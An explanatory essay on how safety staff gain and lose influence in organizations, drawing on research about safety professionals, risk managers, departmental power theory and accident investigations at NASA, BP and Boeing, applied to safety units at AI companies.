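Among the groups that researchers have studied in depth, workplace safety professionals are the closest parallel to an AI company's safety unit. They work to prevent accidents and illness, mostly without authority over the people who do the hazardous work. David Provan, who has held such jobs, and his colleagues at Griffith University in Australia have tried to find out what safety professionals do day to day.

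Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications from the previous 30 years and identified 25 factors that shape the role of safety professionals, which they sorted into institutional, relational (how safety staff deal with other people) and individual factors. They also described four ways safety professionals relate to others in the firm: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. They found little research on what safety professionals did in practice.

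The follow-up study *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) found all 25 factors in real workplaces, but also found that many of them depend on one another. This limits the use of the list, since if a company changes one factor, such as the training of its safety staff, another may cancel the effect.

The group then turned to observation. It used a classification from Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, which separates activities done in the name of safety from the prevention of injuries. The classification has four kinds of safety work, and each has a rough equivalent in an AI company:

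| Kind of safety work | In a factory | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Keeping procedures and records up to date | Completing the file for a launch review |
| Demonstrated | Showing a regulator or customer that the firm manages safety | Writing a public safety report |
| Social | Talking about safety in meetings | Presenting last month's incidents to all staff |
| Physical | Putting a guard on a machine | Retraining the model or adding a filter |

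Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds of safety work. Physical safety work was difficult for them within the organization. They often could not say what a task was meant to achieve, and when their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives took priority.

One likely reason is that a safety professional can update a procedure or hold a meeting without anyone's consent, whereas putting a guard on a machine requires the line manager to give up money and production time. Over a year, work that needs no permission takes up the professional's time. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, done partly for purposes other than preventing injuries. This is a strong claim, but it does not imply that safety staff act in bad faith. People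 can write an honest, careful public safety report on a new model and still have no time left to get the model changed.

Safety specialists have less influence when managers consult them after the main decisions have been made. *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a literature review from the Safety and Health Innovation Network, cites research from 2002 in which managers regularly asked safety staff about specific technical matters but rarely about strategic ones, such as which machine to buy. Once the machine arrives, a safety specialist can still recommend gloves and a warning sign but can no longer influence the purchase. The review also cites a two-decade-old Australian survey in which safety staff spent much more time on protective equipment and procedures than on the design of work. Likewise, a safety unit that first sees an AI model when it is finished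 can still suggest a filter or a usage policy but can no longer influence the choice of training data.

### Which arguments work on managers

Cassandra Madigan and colleagues at the University of Queensland studied persuasion using a standard list of 11 influence tactics from the management scholar Gary Yukl. In the examples below, a hypothetical safety researcher wants the head of product to delay a launch.

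| Tactic | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Shows the test results and estimates what an incident would cost |
| Inspirational appeal | Links the fix to her wish to build a product that hospitals can trust |
| Consultation | Asks her how she would close the gap |
| Collaboration | Offers two testers to help with the repair |
| Apprising | Points out that a launch without incidents would help her career |
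| Ingratiation | Praises the product before raising the fault |
| Personal appeal | Asks for the delay as a favor |
| Exchange | Offers a quicker review next time |
| Coalition | Arrives with the security and legal teams already in agreement |
| Legitimating | Cites the company's safety framework or a regulation |
| Pressure | Keeps asking, or warns of consequences |

In *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, Madigan, Way and colleagues (2020) surveyed 385 safety professionals about the tactics they used and how well these worked. Respondents who relied on rational persuasion and inspirational appeal reported more influence over decision-makers, and those who relied on legitimating and exchange reported less. The respondents' experience, the size of the organization and the maturity of its approach to safety also made a difference.

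An obvious weakness of the survey is that safety professionals rated themselves. In *How do safety professionals influence?*, Rae and Provan, two of the researchers who observed safety professionals at work, doubt that surveys can reveal much about influence, because people are not very aware of how they influence others. Citing rules may also be a result of weak influence rather than a cause of it, since a specialist whose arguments have failed has little to rely on except the rules.

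In a later study, *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?*, Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) asked Australian safety professionals about specific times they had tried to influence someone more senior. Rational persuasion was the most common tactic, often as a detailed business case, and people commonly turned to rules and policies when it failed. Madigan, in *Tactics to influence*, adds that citing rules worked better as a follow-up than as a first attempt. Some of the bad record of legitimating, as this tactic is called, probably comes from its use on managers who had already refused.

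In *Differences between managers' and safety professionals' perceptions of upwards influence attempts*, Madigan, Way and Johnstone (2022) asked both managers and safety professionals about influence tactics. Managers also thought rational persuasion worked best, and they ranked personal appeals and citing rules lowest. Their views are better evidence than safety professionals' ratings of their own tactics, though managers presumably like to think they respond to reasons and not to flattery. Both groups believed that a commanding leadership style drove safety staff toward harder tactics, such as pressure and coalitions, which supports the idea that weak influence partly causes these tactics.

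Hard tactics can still get results. In the Queensland research, safety professionals sometimes got managers to act without convincing them. Provan calls this reluctant compliance and warns that it tends not to last. Whether that matters depends on the safety measure. A filter on dangerous requests works just as well if the product manager resents it, but someone has to decide whether to keep it in the next version.

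Credibility comes up in almost all of this research. The safety professionals in the 2021 study said it helped to understand the business, prepare the case beforehand, have good relations with senior managers and be a trusted source on safety. AMSJ's *Safety professionals "not influential"* describes interviews with safety professionals and senior managers by a researcher named Pryor. She concluded that managers let safety staff they trust advise on strategy, but that most safety staff are confined to the technical side of carrying it out.

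In *How do safety engineers improve their job performance?*, Bunner, Prem and Korunka (2020) surveyed 251 safety engineers in Austria. Engineers who used rational tactics reported more support from management and rated their own job performance higher, and the link was stronger for those with a reputation as experts. Engineers who used pressure or appealed to higher management reported less support, but this link was weaker for recognized experts. The results come from one questionnaire, so they show associations and can't establish what happens when a particular engineer goes over a manager's head.

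### Becoming useful to the line

Staff specialists and line managers inside a firm cannot leave each other the way an independent lawyer and a client can. In *Producing Professional Authority through Scut Work*, Ruthanne Huising studied safety specialists who oversaw university laboratories and needed the cooperation of scientists who had not chosen them. Specialists who kept doing menial work in the laboratories gained authority, while those who passed it on to others struggled to get scientists to comply. Through routine visits, the specialists learned how each laboratory worked in practice and gave the scientists a reason to welcome them.

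For a safety researcher, the equivalent might be cleaning up a test data set that the training team also uses, or sitting with the engineers when a training run breaks at night. This takes time from research, and an ambitious unit will be tempted to leave it to junior staff.

Daudigeos (2013), in *In Their Profession's Service*, studied how occupational safety specialists in a multinational company influenced what it did without having decision rights. They worked mostly unobtrusively, relying on networks inside and outside the firm, adapting their arguments to their audience, and using procedures that managers already followed. An earlier conference paper, *Bringing institutional change inside the organization* (Daudigeos and Pitesa, 2011), suggested that staff professionals can do this because of their "structural nomadism," meaning roughly that their work does not tie them to one place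 in the organization. For example, a specialist who visits eight departments knows which of them has already solved a problem and which manager would support a proposal.

Hasle and Sørensen, whose work the Safety and Health Innovation Network reviews, argue that networks matter because managers who understand a hazard may still resist a solution that disrupts production. Safety staff often assume that understanding the hazard is enough to make managers act. Hasle and Sørensen therefore want safety staff to become "political navigators" who get into the meetings where decisions are made and present solutions in terms of what the people there want.

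A specialist can also influence decisions without attending the meetings where they are made. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015), in *How do risk managers become influential?*, followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. Earlier accounting research had explained the influence of such specialists by their place in the organisational structure and their personal connections. Hall, Mikes and Millo also found an explanation in toolmaking, their term for how risk managers adopt, use and rework tools as they deal with decision-makers. Good tools help risk managers compete with other functional experts for the attention of bank managers, who have many sources of information.

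Suppose a safety unit builds a test that runs overnight on every new version of a model. The results show the training engineers how often each version helped with an attack and how often it refused a legitimate programming request. The engineers need the refusal rate for their own work, so they check the results every day, and they also see the attack rate when they choose between versions. Without a meeting or a memo, the safety unit has changed what they consider in making that choice. The test also reduces the load on the hierarchy, since questions the engineers settle themselves never reach the chief executive.

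The second number has to be useful because, if the page showed only the attacks, engineers would open it only when a rule required them to, probably the week before launch.

### Why the same advice works early and fails late

An invented calculation shows the combined effects of timing, credibility and escalation. Suppose the head of product believes that if the fault causes trouble after release, repairing the damage will take the equivalent of ten weeks of her team's work. She agrees to a fix if the chance of trouble multiplied by ten weeks is greater than the time the fix would take.

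Early in development, the fix takes half a week, so the line manager agrees to it if she thinks the chance of trouble is above 5%. In the last week, the fix takes two weeks and rearranging the launch takes one more, so she agrees only if she thinks the chance is above 30%.

The manager's own first guess is 2%, and the tester's figure is 40%. If she gives the tester's figure a weight *w*, based on how far she trusts the tester, and her own a weight 1 − *w*, her new estimate is 40*w* + 2(1 − *w*) percent. She would change the plan early if this rose above 5%, which requires *w* to be above about 0.08. In the last week she would change it only above 30%, which requires *w* to be above about 0.74. A tester she barely knows can therefore change the plan early, but only someone she trusts more than herself can change it in the last week.

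Now suppose the tester can appeal to the chief executive, and that one appeal in four succeeds, in which case the head of product loses four weeks. The threat adds one week to the expected loss from ignoring the fault, so the chance of trouble only has to exceed 20%, and the necessary trust falls to about 0.47. The threat has this effect even if the tester never appeals. But if the safety unit has appealed against every recent launch and the chief executive now upholds only one appeal in twenty, the threat adds just a fifth of a week, and the necessary trust rises back to about 0.68. Each lost appeal weakens the next threat, which gives a unit another reason to appeal only the worst cases.

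The calculation includes only losses that the head of product cares about, so good timing makes it easier for her to agree but doesn't give her a reason to. If the harm falls on strangers and she expects no blame, she might count the loss as two weeks instead of ten. She would then agree to the early fix only if the chance of trouble were at least 25%, and no late fix would be worthwhile to her.

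### The price of being welcome

A specialist who depends on line managers' goodwill may stop telling them things they dislike. The clearest evidence of this is in Dalton's study, where staff officers gained acceptance partly by not enforcing rules. This was not always a mistake, because an officer who overlooks a minor violation may keep enough goodwill to stop a dangerous one. But he has to judge correctly which violations are minor, and his best source of information is the people who benefit from his leniency.

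Provan, Dekker and Rae (2018), in *Benefactor or burden*, interviewed safety professionals at an energy company and found contradictions in how the interviewees saw their job, including one between influence through relationships and formal authority. The Safety of Work's *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?* describes them as wanting to belong but also needing authority for parts of the work. In interviews, AI ethics staff have also described depending on personal relationships.

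After the 2008 financial crisis, risk staff in banks faced a conflict between influencing the business and staying independent of it. For *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo spent 18 months with several British banks and insurers, mostly talking to their risk staff. Some risk functions tried to become trusted advisers to the business, while others tried to influence it from slightly further away, through training and general awareness. Both approaches were at odds with the "three lines of defence" model that many of the firms had adopted, in which business units manage their own risks, an independent risk function oversees them, and internal auditors check both. Power and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between influence and independence and do not say which side is healthier. They also note that before the crisis, firms ignored or fragmented their control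 functions and gave revenue earners star status. Independent risk functions had not protected those firms because nobody listened to them.

Tools can weaken objections in a less personal way. Engineers who see a test every morning soon treat it as the definition of a safe model and stop discussing harms it does not measure. They can also train a model until it passes. The unit that built the test may hesitate to change it, because a harder version makes last month's progress look worse and annoys the people who rely on it. Power and colleagues saw something similar with trading limits. Some organizations kept them as a means to a business decision, while in others the limits and policies became a system in their own right.

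A recent study of quality managers in 12 Italian hospitals suggests that specialists can gain lasting influence without giving up their independence. These managers work between executives and senior doctors. Journal of Management Studies' *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?* reports that some of them shared what they knew and connected the two groups, which let them move across both domains. Others kept their knowledge opaque and sold it internally as a consulting service. Journal of Management Studies' *Advice to organizational professionals* reports that this second group built a niche of autonomy and authority. A safety unit that did the same would lose a lot, because engineers who cannot see how a test works cannot check it or learn from it how to build a safer model.

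None of these studies followed specialists over time and counted how often they objected before and after they became close to line managers. Hall, Mikes and Millo observed for five years, but to study how risk managers became influential. Evidence on outcomes is also limited. *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013) looked for research on whether safety professionals make workplaces safer, and only two of 58 articles gave strong evidence that they do. INSHPO, an international network of safety organizations, notes in the review that both studies came from construction. Both linked a suitably qualified in-house professional to lower fatality and injury rates. The review also suggests that safety professionals add less when they cannot influence senior managers.

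### Early advice and late review

These studies suggest that a safety unit brings about more change when line managers ask for its advice early and use its tools for their own decisions than when it reviews finished models. Changes are easier to make early, so the unit needs less trust and fewer allies to secure them. This influence is easy to miss because it leaves few formal objections on file.

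Line managers' unprompted requests for advice would be a useful sign of a specialist unit's influence, and a company could count them easily. Power and colleagues ask executives whether they track how often business units approach the risk function for advice. None of the organizations in their study had tried to measure contact between risk staff and the business. The count can mislead, since managers also consult advisers who always agree with them. A company could check for this by having testers from outside the project examine a few models that the embedded specialists had already approved. If the testers regularly found serious faults that the specialists knew about and had not reported, the unit would have gained managers' acceptance by compromising its judgment.

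The risk probably grows with time, because a specialist who has spent a year helping a team build a model has endorsed many of the choices she would now have to criticize. Early advice therefore works best when someone else also reviews the model late in the project, even if that review changes less. Researchers have studied whom this reviewer should report to, mainly in hazardous industries and banks.

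## Why some departments have more power than others

A tester can report a fault early to the right engineer, using a tool the engineer likes, and her unit can still have little influence on the firm's main decisions. If her unit's request for a two-week delay is refused, the same request might succeed coming from the head of sales. According to *Power within organizations* (2012), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked managers in 12 industrial firms which departments had the most power. They put sales first in ten of the firms and research and development almost always last. The departments were on the same level of the organization chart, so formal rank doesn't explain the difference.

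### The theory of strategic contingencies

The French sociologist Michel Crozier found an extreme case in a tobacco plant. Rules covered nearly everything that happened there, but the machines still broke down, and only the maintenance workers could repair them. These workers had far more power than their position suggested because only they could deal with the plant's main uncertainty (summarized in O'Byrne and Leavy, *Horizontal Power Differences*, 1997). When a machine stopped, production had to wait for them, so supervisors had a strong reason to keep them content.

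In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, David Hickson recalls learning of Crozier's idea from a textbook footnote and proposing to colleagues at the University of Alberta that they develop and test it. The resulting paper, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971), traces a department's power to the division of labor instead of to the personality or rank of its head. By the definition quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, a contingency is something one department needs that another department's work affects. The more contingencies a department controls, the more power it has, and that control depends on a combination of three factors.

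Coping with uncertainty means handling something unpredictable so that other departments can work as if it were predictable. According to O'Byrne and Leavy, a department can prevent the problem, forecast it so that others can prepare, or absorb it when it happens. For a safety unit, this might mean training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing what the next model will be able to do, or shutting down an attack already under way.

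Substitutability is how easily the firm could get the same contribution elsewhere. *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department* (Lucas, 1983) gives the example of a legal department, which probably has little power if outside lawyers can do everything it does at an acceptable cost.

Centrality, as Hickson and colleagues define it, combines pervasiveness, the number of other departments that a department's work connects to, and immediacy, how soon the rest of the firm would suffer if that work stopped. A payroll office connects to every department, but the firm could manage without it for a few weeks. The maintenance workers had high immediacy because production stopped when a machine did.

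A department needs more than one of these to have power. An expert on solar storms would have little power in a bakery, even though she copes with uncertainty and is hard to replace, because nobody there depends on her forecasts.

### What the tests found

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues published the first test in 1974, using four departments in each of seven manufacturing firms. They chose breweries and packaging factories because these all had the same simple set of departments. According to Lucas's summary, coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, difficulty of replacement and pervasiveness. A high score for coping was not enough by itself to make a department powerful, and powerful departments tended to score at least moderately on several factors. Production had the most power and accounting the least. Since every firm had the same four departments, the study may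 partly show that production departments are powerful in factories, whatever the reason.

Cohen and Lachman (1988) repeated the test in a very different setting, on 27 subunits of nine health clinics in Israel. Subunits that coped with uncertainty and had work relations with many others again had more power. With these two factors controlled for, neither being hard to replace nor belonging to a recognized profession made a significant difference. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that safety researchers should not expect their qualifications alone to give them power.

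Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, questioned 54 administrators at five universities. She compared the original theory with a modified version in which control of strategic contingencies affects how strongly the other factors lead to power. Her results only partly supported the modified version.

Lucas's own test is closer to the situation of a safety unit because it included a technical service department, which ran the computers. He surveyed managers in 40 plants of three companies about departments' influence over specific decisions and their power in general. In each of the five departments he covered, coping with uncertainty was the factor most strongly related to both. Yet the computer department, which managers rated highly for helping them cope, came last of the five. On a scale from 1 to 7, it scored 2.97 for influence and 3.43 for power, compared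 with 4.97 and 5.70 for production.

Lucas suggested that the theory leaves out how close a department's work is to the firm's mission. In a factory, this closeness favors the production department. He also thought that managers did not realize how much they depended on computers, because they noticed the computer department only when something went wrong.

However, this study's measures of power and coping with uncertainty overlap. One of the questions Lucas used to score power asked about preventing disruptions, which is a way of coping with uncertainty, so part of the link between the two may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. He also collected all his data at one time and acknowledged that they do not establish cause.

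*Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty*, a 1976 dissertation by Dulz, studied sales, manufacturing and engineering departments in 12 small manufacturers. Uncertainty itself was unrelated to a department's power. Departments had more power if others depended on their work, if their part of the environment was complex, or if executives saw them as critical. A department dealing with a turbulent part of the environment also stood out when the rest was calm, but when everything was turbulent, no department could claim to control the uncertainty that mattered. An AI company's environment is turbulent nearly everywhere, so its safety unit competes for attention with people who deal with uncertain training runs, demand and chip supply.

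Chief executives also affect how much power departments have. O'Byrne and Leavy interviewed managers in three young companies and found clear differences in power between departments in only one, where sales and marketing dominated. In another, the founder took part in every decision and kept most of the responsibility for the company's main uncertainty, and managers saw hardly any difference in power between departments. In the third, managers agreed that some departments were more powerful but not on which ones, apparently because they saw little of each other's work. Three cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that where a chief executive is hands-on, a safety unit's influence depends more on that executive's interest in safety than on the unit's position.

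A unit's size may matter less to its power than people expect. In a study of how information gives units power, Ahituv and Carmi (2007) found that size generally had no effect. An announcement that a company has doubled its safety staff is therefore weak evidence that the staff have more influence. A unit's work for the whole firm may also matter more than its dealings with any one department. Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that departments get power from their place in the overall flow of work rather than from the balance of favors between pairs of them. A tester who helps one team clean its data may win that team's goodwill, as described in the previous section, but her unit gains power only if launches in general depend on its work.

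### Outside resources and entrenched power

Some of the uncertainties a firm faces come from other organizations. As Wry and colleagues explain in *More than a Metaphor* (2013), resource dependence theory holds that outsiders who control something vital to a firm can constrain what it does. Nienhüser reviewed the evidence in 2008 and judged the theory well confirmed. The theory implies that power inside the firm goes to the people who can secure these resources or deal with the outsiders who control them.

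Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer, who developed much of this theory, studied it at a university in 1974. They measured a department's power by how many seats it held on important university committees. Departments rated graduate fellowships as the scarcest and most critical resource they needed. According to Welbourne and Trevor's *The Effects of Departmental and Positional Power on Job Evaluation Outcomes* (1996), powerful departments used their power to get more of these fellowships. In a companion study of the university's budget, also from 1974, powerful departments received more money even after the researchers allowed for objective criteria.

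Power seems to matter more when money is short. In *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, Hills and Mahoney (1978) found the clearest signs of coalition politics in a university's budget in years when funds were relatively scarce. Committee seats did not predict a department's budget in their study, but an outside advisory board and outside matching funds did in the lean years. Pfeffer and Moore later compared two campuses of a state university and found that budgets on the poorer campus followed power more closely and student numbers less closely.

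Computing time is the obvious equivalent in an AI company. If these results carry over, a weak safety unit would bear more than its proportional share of a shortage, even if nobody intended to cut safety testing.

Departments can also use power to keep power. Salancik and Pfeffer argued in 1977 that subunits use it "to enhance their own survival through control of scarce critical resources." A department with committee seats gets more money and better-paid posts, which attract able people, who then solve more of the firm's problems. Welbourne and Trevor studied six years of job-grade decisions at a university and found that powerful departments got better outcomes, which fits this cycle. *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* treats ordinary political power as useful because it shifts toward whoever can deal with the firm's current problems. Salancik and Pfeffer worry more about power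 that has become part of formal authority, regulations and information systems, which can shield a firm from changes outside it.

A department can keep its power after the conditions that produced it have changed, which could hurt or help a safety unit. A product department that became powerful while the company struggled to find customers may still control the launch calendar after dangerous misuse has become the larger problem. But a safety unit that gains a permanent seat on the launch committee after an accident may keep it once people have stopped worrying.

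### The same testing unit in different situations

Suppose an AI company has a 12-person unit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The table shows the unit's scores from 0 to 10 on each of the three factors, and the product of those scores. All the numbers are invented. Under the theory, the factors must act together, but there is no formula for combining them. Multiplication is a simple way to make a very low score on one factor hard to offset.

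| Situation | Coping with uncertainty | Hard to replace | Centrality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, testing voluntary | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| Law requires the unit's sign-off | 6 | 9 | 9 | 486 |
| Outside supplier can run the same tests | 4 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Serious incident that the unit had warned about | 9 | 6 | 6 | 324 |

In the quiet period, executives think the tests are useful but do not expect a disaster, and they can launch a product without the results. The law changes this mainly by making the unit more central, because every product now needs its signature before launch. The unit has the same testing skill as before, but it also takes on another uncertainty, whether the company may legally sell the model.

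If an outside company starts to offer the same tests, the unit's product falls to a sixth of what it was. The unit is as good as before, but an executive who dislikes its findings can now go elsewhere. OpenAI admitted outside assessors in November 2026 to add to its own testing, but their role also shows that other people can do some of this work.

When the law and the supplier are both present, the unit's power depends on how the law is worded. If the law accepts a signature from any qualified tester, the scores become 6, 1 and 9, and their product is 54, lower than in the quiet period without any law. The law gives testing more power, but the benefit may go to whoever sells it most cheaply. This result depends on multiplying the scores. With a simple average, the unit would score higher under such a law than without one (5.3 against 4.3). The evidence doesn't settle which method is more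 accurate. Cohen and Lachman's results suggest that replaceability matters less than the table assumes, while Lucas found that it was important for some departments, such as engineering.

After the serious incident, the uncertainty is obvious to everyone, and executives ask for test results at every launch meeting. The increase in the unit's power depends on its having warned them. If it had approved the model, executives might lower its coping score to 3, which would make the product 108. They might then hire an outside firm to check its work, which would lower its score for difficulty of replacement to 2 and the product to 36, half its value before the incident.

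### When success hides the problem

Crozier's maintenance workers mostly absorbed uncertainty by repairing machines after they broke down, so everyone could see what they contributed. When a safety unit succeeds in preventing harm, there is nothing to see, and executives may conclude that the danger was small and the unit unnecessary.

An executive can undervalue a safety unit by mistaking its success for evidence that the danger was small. For example, an executive thinks her company's models are equally likely to be harmless or dangerous. If they are harmless, the chance of a serious incident is 2% a year with or without the safety unit. If they are dangerous, the chance is 3% a year with the unit and 30% without it. Five years pass with the unit in place and no incident. That record is almost as likely with dangerous models as with harmless ones, because the unit prevents most incidents,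 so she should now think it about 51% likely that the models are harmless. If she ignores the unit's effect, she will compare 2% with 30% and arrive at 84%. She may then cut the unit, which would raise the risk to 30% a year if the models are dangerous.

There is little direct evidence that a department loses power when its success makes the problem it handles disappear. The tests of the theory compared departments at one time and did not follow any department through such a change. The closest case is the computer department Lucas studied, where managers underrated work that ran smoothly. But they also thought the department was slow and unresponsive, so its low standing was probably not entirely due to its successes going unnoticed.

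A safety unit can show some of the harm it prevents. It can record attacks that its filters blocked, or show what the model would have done without safeguards. This works best for frequent, small harms. With a rare catastrophe, the unit can only argue that its work prevented one, and executives know that the unit benefits if they believe it.

The theory also implies that specialists have a reason to keep their methods secret. If a department's power comes from uncertainty that only it can handle, explaining its methods reduces that power. For example, once engineers can run the overnight test described in the previous section, the company can keep the test and dismiss the people who wrote it. The unit's influence then lasts only until a new model can do something the test doesn't measure, because nobody remains to write another. A unit that cares about its own position might therefore keep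 the test to itself, which would make the models less safe.

### Demands that survive a quiet year

The problem of invisible success is less serious when someone outside the company demands the work. A regulator can require a signed assessment before each release, whether or not anything went wrong last year. An insurer can charge more or refuse cover if the company cannot document its tests. A hospital buying an AI system can write testing into the contract, and an auditor can refuse to approve the accounts of a company that has not provided for a known risk. In each case, the company loses something this quarter if it neglects the safety unit, so executives can see why they need the unit without imagining a disaster.

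Resource dependence theory predicts that outsiders' demands on a company work best when the company needs something they control. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, report that defense contractors complied more readily with the government's demands when they depended more on it. By this reasoning, a rule matters little to an AI company if the fine for breaking it is small compared with the revenue from an early launch, and a customer's contract matters only if the customer is large or many customers ask for the same thing.

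Firms can also weaken outside demands. Wry and colleagues note that the 1978 book describes practical ways to diffuse, absorb or co-opt them. A company might help to write the standard it has to meet, or choose an auditor who relies on it for most of their income. And if the regulator checks only that a report exists, the company needs the unit to write reports. The unit will then spend its time on what Rae and Provan call demonstrated safety work, and may have a secure budget but little effect on the models. Enforceable outside demands therefore protect the unit's position more reliably than its influence. A demand protects influence too only if it concerns the test results, for instance by barring the release of a model that fails.

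### Who decides which uncertainties matter

In the example, executives recognize the danger after the incident. But companies can interpret the same event in several ways. If a model helps a criminal break into a bank, executives may see a gap in testing, a public relations problem or a reason to lobby against liability laws. The safety unit, the communications staff or the lawyers could gain influence, depending on which view prevails.

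In 1973, the sociologist John Child criticized contingency models of organization for neglecting power. Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that this criticism also applies to the theory of strategic contingencies, even though power is its subject. In his view, the theory explains the influence of some managers over others but takes for granted the wider system of power in which they work. It can explain why maintenance workers have influence in a plant whose owners want constant output, but not why the owners' wishes define what counts as a problem.

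Some of the evidence supports this criticism. Hambrick (1981), in *Environment, strategy, and power within top management teams*, found that executives had more power if they dealt with the main requirement of their industry. But the firm's strategy also affected who had power, and people who already have power help choose the strategy. Dulz found that the department that executives regarded as most critical was also the most powerful, which could mean that powerful departments persuade others that their problems are critical. Lachman, in a 1989 study that O'Byrne and Leavy cite, confirmed the link between critical contingencies and power but disputed which causes which.

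Power can also keep a question from coming up. O'Byrne and Leavy describe research on people who influence which issues reach a decision, or who shape what others want. If a company's leaders and investors see losing the race to a competitor as the main danger, a slower release schedule never reaches the agenda, so nobody has to overrule the safety unit about it.

The criticism limits the theory but does not refute it. Executives cannot define every uncertainty as they please. For example, it is hard to describe a product that has just caused a public disaster as a success. They have much more freedom to define the uncertainty when the harm is gradual, disputed or far away. The theory is probably most useful just after an incident and least useful when people still disagree about whether there is a danger.

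### When influence should rise and fall

A safety unit's influence should therefore rise after an incident, especially one it had warned about, and when outsiders make enforceable demands. It should fall in quiet periods and when the company can buy the unit's work elsewhere or automate it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and its decision to shelve a planned release fit the prediction about incidents, although they don't show which unit gained influence.

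A safety unit's influence should usually rise faster after an incident than it later falls, since a unit that wins a rule or a committee seat keeps it for some time after concern has faded. A safety unit that wants lasting influence has to use the months after an incident to get a rule that is hard to repeal and names the company's own testers. Product managers have the opposite interest, and may instead offer more staff or a larger budget, which the next executive can take away more easily.

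The prediction about buying or automating the work is less certain than the one about incidents, because the studies disagree about whether replaceability matters. It could also fail if automation frees testers to look for dangers that no tool can yet detect. But executives would have to believe such dangers exist, which is harder after several years without incidents.

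## Independent reporting lines versus integration: evidence from hazardous industries and banks

A safety unit that gains power after an incident can use it to ask for its own reporting line, so that its staff no longer answer to the managers whose work they check. Investigators of major accidents have often recommended the same change. However, research on early advice favors placing safety staff inside line teams, and team heads usually expect to supervise the people on their teams. Companies therefore tend to treat independence and integration as alternatives.

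### The case for each arrangement

The case for a separate reporting line starts from the earlier point that testers tend to follow the boss who decides their raises. If that boss is the head of product, a tester who wants a good raise can usually find reasons to think a doubtful result is harmless, even without any threat. Even a fair-minded head of product hears the doubts first and may decide they are resolved, so the chief executive never learns of them. The Safety and Health Innovation Network warns that safety staff in this position can become "captured" and work mainly to protect the manager, often by producing paperwork to show compliance. It adds that line managers find it harder to disregard advice from someone outside their chain of command.

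A separate department also gives safety specialists a senior post to aim for. Minnick (2014) points out in *Organizational Reporting Structure* that a specialist who works for a line manager may have to change occupation to move up, for example by becoming an engineer.

The case for integration is that the right to object is of little use to safety specialists who don't know what there is to object to. Specialists in a separate department may hear about a decision only when it is hard to reverse, and line staff may see them as outsiders who enforce rules. Line managers may also come to see safety as the safety department's job. A manager responsible for both meeting the schedule and preventing harm has to weigh one against the other, while separate departments can each defend one and ignore the other.

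Dan Petersen, who wrote about safety management in the 1970s, wanted the benefits of both independence and integration. By Minnick's account, he thought that safety staff should have an influential boss who wants safety, a channel to the top, and a place under the executive in charge of the firm's main activity. Minnick remarks that this is easier to state than to achieve. One difficulty in an AI company is that the executive in charge of the main activity is also responsible for meeting launch dates.

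### What accident investigators recommended

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle program set and could waive its own technical requirements while also being responsible for cost and schedule. The safety staff depended on the program for funding, and the board described them as present but passive in the discussions that mattered.

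The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

After the *Challenger* accident of 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office that reported to the head of NASA, and the agency set one up. The Columbia board later found that this office had no direct control over the safety staff in the programs, whose funding still came from the programs and the space centers. An independent reporting line can therefore leave decisions much as they were if the safety office lacks its own budget and staff.

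After losing *Columbia*, NASA created a technical authority and a separate engineering and safety center. It later divided the technical authority among engineering, safety and medical specialists, who work alongside the programs but answer to someone outside them. The shuttle then flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the change worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two in three chance of completing another 22 safely.

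Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, similarly argues from two accidents involving the oil company BP that engineers and safety specialists should have their own reporting line to the top executives. *Failure to Learn* (2008) covers the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, and *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) covers the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. BP gave the heads of its business units a lot of freedom as long as they met their targets, and engineers and safety specialists largely answered to managers inside those units. Specialists who wanted money for a repair therefore had to ask the people whose targets the repair would hurt.

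The Gulf of Mexico case also contains evidence for integration. Shortly before the blowout, BP had reorganized its drilling from a project structure, in which responsibility for each well was local, to a functional one. According to *Safety and Organizational Design Factors* (Lauver and Trank, 2012), the chief counsel of the national commission on the spill linked this change to slower decisions and to confusion over who was responsible for safety. The confusion may have come from the functional structure itself or from changing structures in the middle of a difficult well, and a single accident cannot show which.

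BP's response combined the two positions. In autumn 2010 it set up a safety and operational risk function whose head reported to the chief executive. The function placed its own staff in the operating businesses and gave them the power to intervene.

At Boeing, the problem was managers' power over engineers. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business leaders for each airplane and only secondarily to the chief engineer. A committee of Boeing's board recommended reversing this, and in September 2019 the company announced that engineers would report through the chief engineer to the chief executive. It also created a safety organization to review concerns from across the company.

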